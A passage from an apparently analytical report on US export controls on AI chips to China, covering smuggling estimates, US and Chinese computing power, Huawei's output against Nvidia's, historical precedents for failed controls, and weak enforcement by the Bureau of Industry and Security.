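The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from CNAS. Customs records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

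Smuggled chips also cost more. In one case in Epoch AI's list, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the maker's price sold for $103 million, and in another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. The controls worked like a tax of 106 percent on the buyers in the first case and 28 percent on those in the second.

### American and Chinese computing power

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) gave the United States 75 percent and China 15 percent as of March 2025. That earlier count covered only large systems that the researchers could identify, which they thought were 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the difference between the two figures for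 China doesn't show that its share fell.

Even heavy smuggling would not change the ranking. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100s is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and its highest estimate is about 7 percent. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's stock, so smuggling matters much more to Chinese developers than to the comparison with America. Chips are counted by location, so those a Chinese company rents in Malaysia do not count as Chinese. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Most of the renting was legal until November 2026.

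China cannot yet replace these chips itself. Epoch AI compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will therefore produce less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, according to a model's central estimate. About half of Huawei's chips that year will use slower memory than leading AI chips normally have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had reached nearly the same percentage, assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025. It called that assumption very aggressive because the number was double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now treats 800,000 as the most likely figure. Huawei did much better than most observers had expected but stayed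 far behind because Nvidia's output also grew.

The 2026 figure includes foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made memory. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China's total supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. These forecasts suggest that the control on memory constrains Huawei more than the limits on finished chips do.

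Chinese developers also complain of a shortage of computing power. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In a December 2025 paper, DeepSeek said that its V3.2 model had narrower knowledge than leading American models because it was trained with less computation. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that Chinese laboratories had to spend most of their computing power on serving customers. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

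Executives have an interest in blaming their supplies, but they were also admitting weakness to investors and customers, and their accounts match the production figures. Lower revenue also helps explain China's small share. Epoch AI calculates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than American companies even in an open market. Nobody can measure how much of the gap the controls caused.

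### Lewis's history of failed controls

James Lewis, a former official at the State and Commerce departments, thinks the controls will end by strengthening China. Lewis bases this on the record since the 1980s:

- **Machine tools.** After tools sold to the Soviet Union helped it make quieter submarine propellers, Washington tightened its controls. American toolmakers lost their business to foreign ones, and the country now depends on imports, some of them from China.
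- **Satellites.** China launched American satellites until the late 1990s, and American experts could inspect its rockets. Washington then blocked the exports, including European satellites with American parts. Europe paid for its own component makers, China continued with its Long March rocket, and smaller American suppliers left the business.
- **Encryption.** The government restricted exports of encryption software until 1999, and foreign companies began to displace American ones. After it lifted the restrictions, American companies took the lead in internet software.
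- **Drones.** Washington refused to sell armed drones to Turkey, which developed its own and now competes for sales around the world.

Lewis adds that European satellite makers and foreign encryption companies advertised their products as free of American parts. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2024 that chip customers were starting to behave the same way.

The cases show that a control can hurt American sellers when buyers can turn to other suppliers, but they are less conclusive about the cause. American toolmakers were already losing to Japanese competitors in the early 1980s, and Japanese and Norwegian companies supplied the Soviet propeller tools. That episode supports joint controls with allies at least as well as it supports having no controls. The encryption case supports Lewis's claim about the harm, but it also shows that an industry can recover once the government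 changes its policy.

Encryption is also easier to copy than AI chips. A good programmer can write encryption software from published mathematics, while a competitor to Nvidia needs advanced factories, memory and years of experience. Lewis argues that Washington can block less than it used to, after thirty years of technology spreading around the world. This is true of most dual-use goods, but advanced chipmaking has become more concentrated over the same period. He mentions one successful control, on designs for parts of military jet engines, where the know-how was as hard to copy as the product.

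His longer-term prediction is harder to dismiss. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Over the past year it overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The controls and Beijing's own import limits gave Huawei this market. Whether it can use the money to catch up depends mainly on memory and manufacturing, which the United States also restricts.

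### Late rules and few inspectors

Supporters of the controls reply that Washington has never properly enforced them. IFP's main example is the existing supercomputer rule. The H20 was below the limits on chips, but sellers still needed a license if they knew it would go into a Chinese supercomputer. In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s worth $16 billion. IFP calculated that the buyers would need around 500 data centers, each with fewer than about 2,700 H20s, to stay under the supercomputer definition. It argued that this was implausible because AI companies gain from putting chips together, so BIS could have stopped the sales without a new rule. Shortly after IFP published its argument, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it a license was required.

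IFP also blames slow rulemaking. Plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before BIS issued the rule in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. People working in AI saw almost a year earlier that chips like the H20 would matter for developing advanced models. IFP wanted a government team of technical experts to warn officials about such changes. The team would shorten the delays but not the consultation with other departments and allies, when plans usually leak.

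The government also has trouble seeing what happens after a sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the controls depend on three abilities: checking how a buyer uses chips, detecting diversion through other countries, and keeping restricted companies from getting equivalent computing power by renting it or combining weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers identify their customers.

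Sellers do much of the checking on buyers. Nvidia requires buyers of its most powerful servers to accept inspections, but GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro often leave these to local salespeople, who have an incentive to make the sale. Prosecutors allege that smugglers in the Super Micro case showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with sending 74 of these powerful servers to China, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued were too big to smuggle. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that American officials have also found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its buyers.

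BIS has few people to oversee those who do the checking. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. Prosecutors valued the servers in the Super Micro case alone at $2.5 billion. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia, the region through which most of the alleged smuggling passed. The Justice Department has brought roughly six cases. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same route in four of them, with shell companies and false paperwork, so a few more investigators who knew the pattern might have made a real difference.

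The shortage of inspectors probably widens the perimeter too. To catch a smuggler in Malaysia, BIS needs officers, informants and help from the local police, whereas it can require a license for every shipment there just by writing a rule, which leaves exporters to prove that their customers are genuine. The addition of five countries in November 2026 fits this pattern. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department gave no evidence country by country, and did not estimate how much diversion it could have stopped by enforcing the existing rules better. Licensing does let officials check a buyer before the chips leave, which is easier than finding the chips afterwards. But BIS staff have to read each application, and those who do are not available to visit data centers.
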